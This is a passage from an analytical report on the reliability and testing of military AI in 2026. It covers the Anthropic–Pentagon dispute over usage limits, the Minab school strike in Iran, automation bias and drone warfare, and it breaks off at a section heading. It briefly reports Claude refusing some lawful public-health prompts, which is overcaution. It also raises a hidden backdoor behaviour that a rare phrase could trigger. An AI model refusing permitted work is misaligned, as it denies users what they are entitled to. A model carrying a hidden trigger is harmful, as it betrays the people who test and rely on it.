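The strategy's results also suggest that rules were not the only cause of delay. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and has not explained how the projects are going. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the June memorandum but says that the Pentagon's earlier efforts neglected hiring people who understand AI. Waiving rules cannot supply those people, whom the department needs both to adopt AI and to test it.

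### What Congress has proposed

The annual defence bill could turn some department policies into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could not override it. The bill would require that commanders be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch it off, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. According to Liang, the bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out another senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

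Two of the committee's provisions concern reliability. The operational testing office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and the department would have to keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record would help researchers study whether haste reduces reliability, if they could see it and units reported their mistakes honestly. But if Congress adds to the testing office's duties and also accepts the two-thirds cut in its budget, the office may have to approve tests it has not examined properly.

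The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and told the department to "maximize uses" of the new systems. The bill's text on safeguards mostly follows a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The House committee's version would instead tell the department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues as it does so, which would leave the department free to change the rules again.

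*U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Congress was still considering the safeguards. Congress had not enacted the final bill by early December, and the two chambers could drop the Senate's stricter provisions when they agree on a common text.

### China, Russia, Britain and India

Chinese specialists have written fairly openly about unreliable military AI. In the dozens of Chinese-language articles that Sam Bresnick reviewed for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, defence writers worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the results. The articles mostly predate current language models, and engineers who describe a problem may be asking for money to solve it. Even so, the articles are evidence that the PLA is not indifferent to reliability.

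China's PLA also has formal rules for testing weapons. In force since February 2022, they provide for performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once a weapon is in service, much like the American sequence. Public evidence of how the PLA applies these rules is lacking. China publishes no equivalent of GAO's reviews, and it is unclear how its testers handle updates to AI software. Generals who want to please the Communist Party's leaders may also be reluctant to report that a favoured system has failed.

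Even less is public about Russia. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have cited guidelines their defence ministry adopted in 2022, which call for human control of AI weapons. But Russia does not publish the test results that would show whether its forces follow them. The US national commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would test less than the United States. That may be correct, but public evidence cannot confirm it for either country.

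Britain has added safeguards and deadlines at nearly the same time. Its Ministry of Defence published five principles for AI in 2022, one of them reliability. In November 2024 it issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to manage safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for contracts within two years for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for quick commercial purchases. A project could meet these contracting deadlines and still test fully, but they could also leave officials too little time to write testable requirements.

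In October 2024, India's defence ministry issued a framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, with reliability and robustness among its criteria. The framework shows that a country with two nuclear-armed rivals can adopt new safeguards, at least on paper. India has a disputed border with China and fought a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. It is not publicly known whether Indian programmes have delayed or rejected any system because of the framework.

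The comparison may make the United States look worse than it is, because American auditors publish their findings. The evidence for the other four countries is mainly rules and official statements, which show little about what happens when a programme is late.

### Rivalry or domestic politics

At least two events in January 2025 could help explain why American policy changed direction between 2020 and 2026. Trump returned to office with new officials who disliked the old rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that came close to the best American ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. Neither rivalry with China by itself nor party politics fully explains the change, because the two countries were already military rivals and Trump was already president when the department adopted its ethical principles in 2020.

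The official documents support both explanations. The January strategy refers to an "AI arms race", but it also criticises diversity programmes, which are unrelated to Chinese weapons. The June memorandum first blames previous administrations for too much bureaucracy, then says competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This is close to the reasoning behind a race to the bottom, but the memorandum does not call for lower standards in response and promises "rigorous oversight".

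The domestic explanation is stronger for the cut to the testing office, because Hegseth justified it as a way to save money and remove duplication. An internal paper would be evidence for rivalry if it showed that officials chose which posts to remove in order to speed up programmes competing with particular Chinese systems. If they only set a lower number of staff and left the office to manage, rivalry probably had little to do with the cut.

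The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would be the best evidence of whether the January strategy was mainly a response to rivalry or to impatience with bureaucracy. If rivalry is the main cause, the board's waivers should cite intelligence about a rival and be most common for weapons where China is close to the United States or ahead. If it is impatience, the board should waive rules just as readily for payroll software. Drafts of the June memorandum could also help by showing whether officials weakened the testing provisions after news from China or after an argument with a supplier.

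Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analysed the June memorandum less than three weeks after Trump signed it, so Chinese scholars are clearly following American policy. But a race to the bottom would also require PLA officials to relax their own tests in response, and there is no public evidence that they have.

A later American government may provide a simpler test of whether domestic politics or rivalry with China caused the present changes. If it restored the testing office's staff and the 2024 rules while facing the same competition from China, domestic politics would look like the main cause. If a government of the other party kept the waivers and the 30-day target, rivalry would become the more likely explanation, although new rules can also survive just because suppliers and officials have grown used to them.

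## How competition among AI suppliers affects safeguards

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can set safeguards by forbidding some uses of a model or warning that it is not ready for them. A buyer that does not depend on the company can avoid these limits by switching to another supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department excluded the company and signed agreements with its competitors.

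### One buyer and several sellers

Suppose a defence ministry will choose one of three companies that offer equally good models. The winner would make $60 million in profit from the contract. Each company wants to forbid one use of its model, and winning without that limit would cost it $20 million in damaged reputation and lost staff. The ministry prefers a model with no limits.

If all three companies insist on the limit, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the contract and earns $20 million on average. A company that drops the limit alone is certain to win and keeps $40 million. All three therefore drop it, and each then has a one-in-three chance of $40 million, or about $13 million on average. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with companies in place of states. They could avoid this outcome by agreeing to keep the limit, though competition law might forbid such an agreement.

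The ministry can use the same power to raise standards. If it accepts only models that have passed an independent test costing each company $10 million, all three will pay because they still expect to make money. The US Navy used its buying power this way after the loss of the submarine Thresher, when it began to demand evidence for every part that kept water out of a submarine. But if the test cost $25 million, one of the three companies would do better to withdraw, and the ministry would have fewer models to choose from.

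The hope of government work may already encourage some companies to offer safeguards. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts, while the White House worked with them on safety measures. Those measures are secret, so outsiders cannot judge them.

An AI supplier with many other customers can afford to refuse a military buyer's terms. Anthropic's main agreement with the US Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company earned billions from other customers.

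### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the defence department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

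In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

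The January 2026 strategy required "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts. On 24 February Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

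Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic estimated that these measures, if they remained fully in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of its agreement with the department. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. The real loss would therefore probably have been smaller.

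In the example of the three companies, a firm that insists on its limit loses only the contract, but Anthropic stood to lose much more. Other suppliers considering a similar refusal now have to fear that the government could exclude them, as well as that competitors could replace them.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the order against Anthropic, and later published part of the contract. The published text allows use for all lawful purposes, but rules out using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09. After public criticism, OpenAI added in early March that the department would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept its models in the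 cloud, behind safety software that it runs itself. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

The clause on weapons forbids little by itself, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting the directive, because the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. The cloud condition may matter more, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot consult a model in a distant data centre. But software at a headquarters could still use the model to choose targets and send them to weapons over a working link.

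Other companies accepted similar wording. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses by late February. In April, the news site The Information reported that Google's agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

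Kane and Chaudhry note that the number of suppliers on the most highly classified networks grew from one to eight in May, after the dispute with Anthropic. The newly cleared companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Some of these mainly sell chips or computing, so the department gained fewer than seven new developers of leading models, but still enough to replace any one developer.

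Competition therefore weakened the limits on use without removing them entirely. Clauses that mostly follow the law and the department's own policies replaced Anthropic's two flat prohibitions. Anthropic's rivals may have kept those clauses partly for their staff, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### The government's case

The government's central argument is that public officials, not AI suppliers, should decide when the state uses force. Voters can remove a president, Congress can pass laws and judges can enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander whose software combined models from four suppliers would have to follow four sets of rules that no legislature wrote.

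Limits set by private suppliers could also fail in an emergency. Emil Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even occasional exceptions by telephone would be a poor arrangement in a war, because an officer with missiles ten minutes away cannot wait for a supplier to answer.

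Officials also feared that Anthropic might withdraw its software. Contractors had built Claude into military systems, and an Anthropic executive had questioned one contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make Claude stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

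Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what the system will do. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for labelling the company a security risk.

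### The company's case

Amodei told the department that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not on doubts about the military's expertise. A developer sees its model fail in thousands of settings before any customer does, so its warnings about what the model cannot do deserve weight.

Anthropic's supporters can also point out that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The department can waive many of its own rules for autonomous weapons, so a promise to follow them partly leaves the buyer to set its own limits. Agencies can also lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers. They could then legally use a language model to combine millions of these records into profiles that human analysts would never have had time to assemble.

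Anthropic also did not try to stop the department from switching suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. In May the company's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs in support of the company, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

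One weakness of the argument from expertise is that Anthropic cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, so it knows more about the model in general than about how well the model performs in military systems. Anthropic also described the limits as essential to its purpose and values, so reliability was not its only reason for them.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description, because the law concerns hidden attacks and the company had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond.

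Lin relied mostly on evidence about timing. Hegseth announced the designation one business day before the date on Michael's memo justifying it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic that a contract was "very close". Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law that the majority read more broadly, to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic has no switch for turning off a deployed model, but the majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use old versions forever. On free speech, the majority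 held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as requiring deception. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

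On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

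### Limits on use and standards of reliability

A use limit forbids a task no matter how well the system performs it, while a reliability standard sets how well the system must perform before anyone may rely on it. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would mostly apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability and could lapse as models improve. But the company does not appear to have published a failure rate at which it would lift that limit, so nobody could test whether Claude had reached it.

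The dispute does not seem to have changed the department's own tests. Before it approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies check its security and try it on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work. Accepting "all lawful uses" does not exempt a supplier from any of these tests. Nothing public indicates that the replacement models had lighter tests, although the department has not published results that would settle the matter.

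Removing a supplier's restrictions can make a system more reliable, because a model that refuses lawful orders is unreliable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that its commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to adjust it. A military medical unit planning for a nerve gas attack could have the same trouble. But removing the restrictions could also make the system less safe, because the same refusals might stop someone from misusing it.

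In court, the government first said it feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off, and later that it might hide a harmful change in a new version. A model could in principle pass 3,000 ordinary trials and still contain a behaviour that appears only in response to one rare phrase. But the government conceded that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other "black box" model. If tests cannot find a hidden behaviour in Claude, they will probably miss one in a competitor's model too, so excluding one company does not solve the problem. The June memorandum's rule against changing a system without federal approval is more useful because it applies to every supplier.

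The dispute could still reduce reliability indirectly by making suppliers less candid. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Suppose engineers at a rival company find that its model mistakes ambulances for army trucks in 2 percent of drone images. The department needs to know, but the company's managers may worry that advising against the use will look like another refusal. No such case is public. The department does expect suppliers to use their judgement about some dangers. In June, Michael said that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about how people might turn their models into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

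Having more suppliers could improve reliability if the department gave them all the same test and bought the model that failed least. But testing more models takes more testers. If the department divides 3,000 trials equally among eight models, each gets 375, and even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 125. A perfect record for a single model given all 3,000 trials would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000.

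## Reliability and human checking under wartime pressure

An armed force at war has better reasons to use an imperfect system than one at peace. Suppose a brigade loses 30 soldiers a month to enemy artillery. If a new system for finding the guns would save 10 of them, but its mistakes would kill one soldier a month by friendly fire, the brigade would be better off using it.

Accidents also stand out less in a war. The V-22 fleet stopped flying for more than a year after its second crash in 2000, but a brigade that is losing 30 soldiers a month may barely notice one more death, especially if nobody can tell whose shell caused it. Civilian deaths can go uncounted. If the brigade counted only its own losses, it would still record nine fewer a month even if the new system also killed five villagers a month.

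Wartime pressure also changes testing, because combat becomes the main test. Combat includes conditions that testers struggle to imitate, such as a real enemy and exhausted operators. But soldiers and civilians are harmed when systems fail, and an armed force learns from those failures only if someone finds out what happened and tells the people who can fix the system.

### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

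The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, still used Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used the two together to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war.

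By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that these included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but journalists documented wrecked civilian buildings. At this scale, mislabelling one target in 1,000 would have led to about 13 mistaken strikes. Even if software made each strike more accurate, the total number of mistakes could still rise if commanders approved more strikes as a result, an effect known as risk compensation. A commander could answer that a faster campaign may end the war sooner.

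### Minutes per target

The time available to check each target depends on the number of people checking:

minutes per target = review teams × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

The formula uses all 1,440 minutes in a day, which assumes that every team works around the clock, in shifts. The US military has not published how many teams it has, so the table assumes 20.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target with 20 teams | Teams needed for an hour per target |
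|---|---|---|
| 340 (campaign average) | 85 | 15 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 29 | 42 |
| 5,000 | under 6 | 209 |

Kane and Chaudhry take the last row's figure from the book *Project Maven*, which says the programme has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. US forces struck far fewer per day in Iran, so the row shows what the software can produce more than what commanders have used.

The averages may make the checking look more rushed than it was. Planners prepare many targets long before a war, so a team may be confirming an old decision instead of making a new one. Teams can also spend more time on some targets than on others. On the first day, 20 teams would have had 28,800 minutes between them. If 800 of the targets were isolated radars and bunkers that took ten minutes each, the teams could have spent 104 minutes on each of the other 200.

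This works only if the teams can tell which targets are difficult. A building that the database lists as part of a naval base looks easy. A reviewer who checks only the database will approve it whether the review takes six minutes or six hours. Extra time helps only when the reviewer also has an independent source to check, such as a recent satellite photograph.

### The strike on the school in Minab

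On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, while the news site The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. The open-source investigators Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, and ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Within a week, an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

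The school building was once part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images confirm that between 2013 and 2016 Iran fenced it off from the base, repainted it in bright colours and added playgrounds. According to the legal-analysis site Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed that the school was on the American target list.

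At least two safeguards could have caught the mistake. Years before the war, an intelligence analyst had written a note about changes at the site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: the missed note and targeting systems that did not exchange information. In a July letter, Senator Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

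The other safeguard was in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, which contained alerts that intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), based on CNN's reporting. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

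On this evidence, the main causes were old data and the decisions of people who had been warned about it. AI's part is less clear. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. No published finding establishes whether Maven ranked the site highly that day, or whether commanders would have skipped the warnings if the software had not produced so many other targets. A better AI model might not have helped, since it could have made no errors of its own and still used the wrong label.

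This account relies largely on anonymous officials because the Pentagon has been slow to publish its own. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, and Central Command held on to it. A US official told Cohen the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Trump has said he does not think there can be a conclusive report.

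Critics have drawn broader lessons than the evidence from Minab supports. Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, told journalists that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time to verify targets, and called growing reliance on software "a race to the bottom" (MyJoyOnline). Palantir says the militaries using its software make the decisions. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is reasonable for fast targeting in general, but it does not establish what went wrong in Minab, where people had the information they needed to stop and chose to continue.

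The Minab strike supports the claim that commanders in a hurry will bypass a check that is already on their screens, but not the broader claim that rivals are in a race to the bottom. Iran was not threatening to overtake the United States in AI targeting. The pressure came from the opening of a war in which the United States was attacking, and planners of a surprise attack have a military reason to hit many targets before the enemy can move.

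### Automation bias

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders ignored their software's warnings, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. But they also accepted a stored label without checking it, which is a form of automation bias. Psychologists divide the bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

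In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. They gave students a simple flight simulator with reliable instruments. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report an event or gave bad advice. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

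Training does not remove the problem. In a related study by Mosier and colleagues, professional airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning responded by shutting down a working engine.

Researchers have published much less evidence on people who choose military targets. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to defer to it, and those who knew more were better calibrated. In an experiment with serving Dutch police officers, Friso Selten and colleagues found that the officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining a recommendation did not make them trust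 it more. This may be the more worrying pattern for targeting, because an officer who expects to find a naval base will readily believe software that reports one.

Accountability seems to improve human checking. When Skitka and colleagues told participants that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, they made fewer errors of omission and commission. An armed force that investigates its mistaken strikes and tells its officers the results gives them a similar reason to check.

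### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft despite having human operators in the loop. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, and the battery had no link to a headquarters that could have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

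A day later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot battery. Nobody died, but on 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Army had changed some of its procedures in the ten days since the loss of the Tornado, but the changes did not prevent this shootdown.

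The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later explained why such mistakes were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With thousands of friendly flights for every real missile, even a very rare identification fault could kill someone. The crews were also prepared for a heavy missile attack, in which a few seconds' delay might be fatal, and they kept the same habits when most of what flew overhead was friendly.

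The board also found that the identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Haste in 2003 therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since the fault had been neglected in peacetime. Wartime pressure made the problem worse because the crews had a minute to compensate for it.

### Fast repairs in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that war can make weapons more reliable. Both sides rely on small drones that a pilot steers through a live camera view, and both jam the radio links. Ukrainian manufacturers often talk directly to the teams that fly their drones. If Russian jammers move to a new frequency, a manufacturer can hear about it the same day and send a modification within days or weeks. A peacetime programme might take a year to schedule the trial that would reveal the problem.

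Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's camera-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets. They also reported that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can be worth buying even if it fails most of the time.

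AI is improving the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a team needed one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. Her figures draw on interviews with people in Ukraine's drone programme, and no independent trial has confirmed them. They may be too high, because manufacturers have a reason to be optimistic and teams may save the better drones for easier targets.

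Such rates also depend heavily on which attempts count. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who flew with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43 percent of its flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical faults.

Even with these doubts, the war in Ukraine is a problem for the race-to-the-bottom argument. Competition with Russia has pushed Ukrainian manufacturers both to work faster and to make more reliable drones, because crews soon abandon a brand that keeps missing. Russian manufacturers face the same pressure, so each side's improvements force the other to improve.

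### Errors that combat feedback misses

Frontline use reveals common faults much faster than rare ones. If new software raises a drone's success rate from 15 to 75 percent, a team that flies it 20 times can expect 15 hits instead of three, and will notice within a day or two. If the software also switches to the wrong vehicle once in 500 flights, the same team, flying 20 drones a day, would see this about once every 25 days. By then the team may have a newer version with different faults.

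Pooling results from many drone crews would help. The Ukrainian system OCHI had gathered about two million hours of video from more than 15,000 crews by the end of 2024, according to Reuters. With that much video, engineers could in principle find errors too rare to show up on any test range, but they would still need to know which version of the software each drone carried and what it actually hit.

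The second requirement is harder to meet. Drone video usually shows whether an explosion happened, but not always who was inside the vehicle that was hit. Ukrainian units also earn points for hits they confirm on video, and can exchange the points for new equipment. This encourages them to record successes but not to look for mistakes. A manufacturer may take the destruction of a civilian's van as proof that the guidance works, though it would count a missed tank as a failure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

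United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by small drones in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, with most of the casualties in areas that Ukraine held and Russia was attacking. People flew most of the drones by live video, and some of the attacks seem to have been deliberate, so these figures do not measure AI errors. Because pilots may choose to attack civilians, drones can become much more accurate without making civilians any safer.

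The American response to Minab was even further from the Ukrainian ideal of quick feedback. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally have reviewed all the satellite images and other intelligence after such a strike, but by early July nobody had asked them to. The US official disputed that this was improper and said the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Other sources blamed a fear of embarrassment. A year earlier, the agency had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its director later lost the job.

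To learn how often targeting fails, an armed force would have to check a random sample of its strikes, not only those that drew complaints or news coverage. If investigators examined 300 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran and found no wrong targets, they could put the error rate below about 1 in 100, which would still allow for up to 130 mistaken strikes. If they checked 3,000 and again found none, that limit would fall to about 13. The work would be slow, and hard to do in enemy territory without witnesses, but satellite images alone would have shown a playground in Minab.

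## International rules and what could keep standards up

No international rule sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials for military AI. Several rules call for testing, but each state decides what counts as a test and whether it has tested enough.

| Rule | Who has accepted it | What it asks about testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | More than 170 states, including China and Russia but not the United States, Israel or India | A legal review of every new weapon | Each state, in private if it likes |
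| NATO principles (2021) | All NATO members | Testing within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Each member, or NATO for shared systems |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nearly 60 states, including the United States but not China or Russia | "Appropriate and rigorous" testing, and a way to switch systems off | Nobody |
| REAIM summit declaration (2026) | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Risk assessments, robust testing and training | Nobody |

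### What the existing rules require

Of these four, only Article 36 is legally binding. It requires the legal review described in the section on testing whenever a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, but it specifies no tests. A state could base its review on 20 trials or 20,000. It does not have to publish the review or tell anyone that it took place, and only a minority of the parties have disclosed a regular procedure. American planners therefore learn very little about Chinese or Russian testing from both countries being parties.

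NATO's principles cover more of a system's life cycle. Their wording on reliability closely follows the US defence department's 2020 principle, and the Political Declaration has similar wording. All three call for testing within "well-defined uses", a requirement that suits tank-recognition software better than general-purpose language models. NATO has since worked on common certification and testing, but each member still decides how much evidence its own forces need.

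The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. It asks states to train people to resist automation bias and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems. It also asks them to check that the safety features of systems that keep learning after deployment have not become worse. This check is a sensible response to the problem of updates, but no inspector or secretariat verifies that states do it. The revision removed the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

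The REAIM summits (for "responsible AI in the military domain") began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul the next year, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. Support fell as the texts became more detailed, though the American refusal may owe as much to the change of president as to the text.

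### The Geneva conference of November 2026

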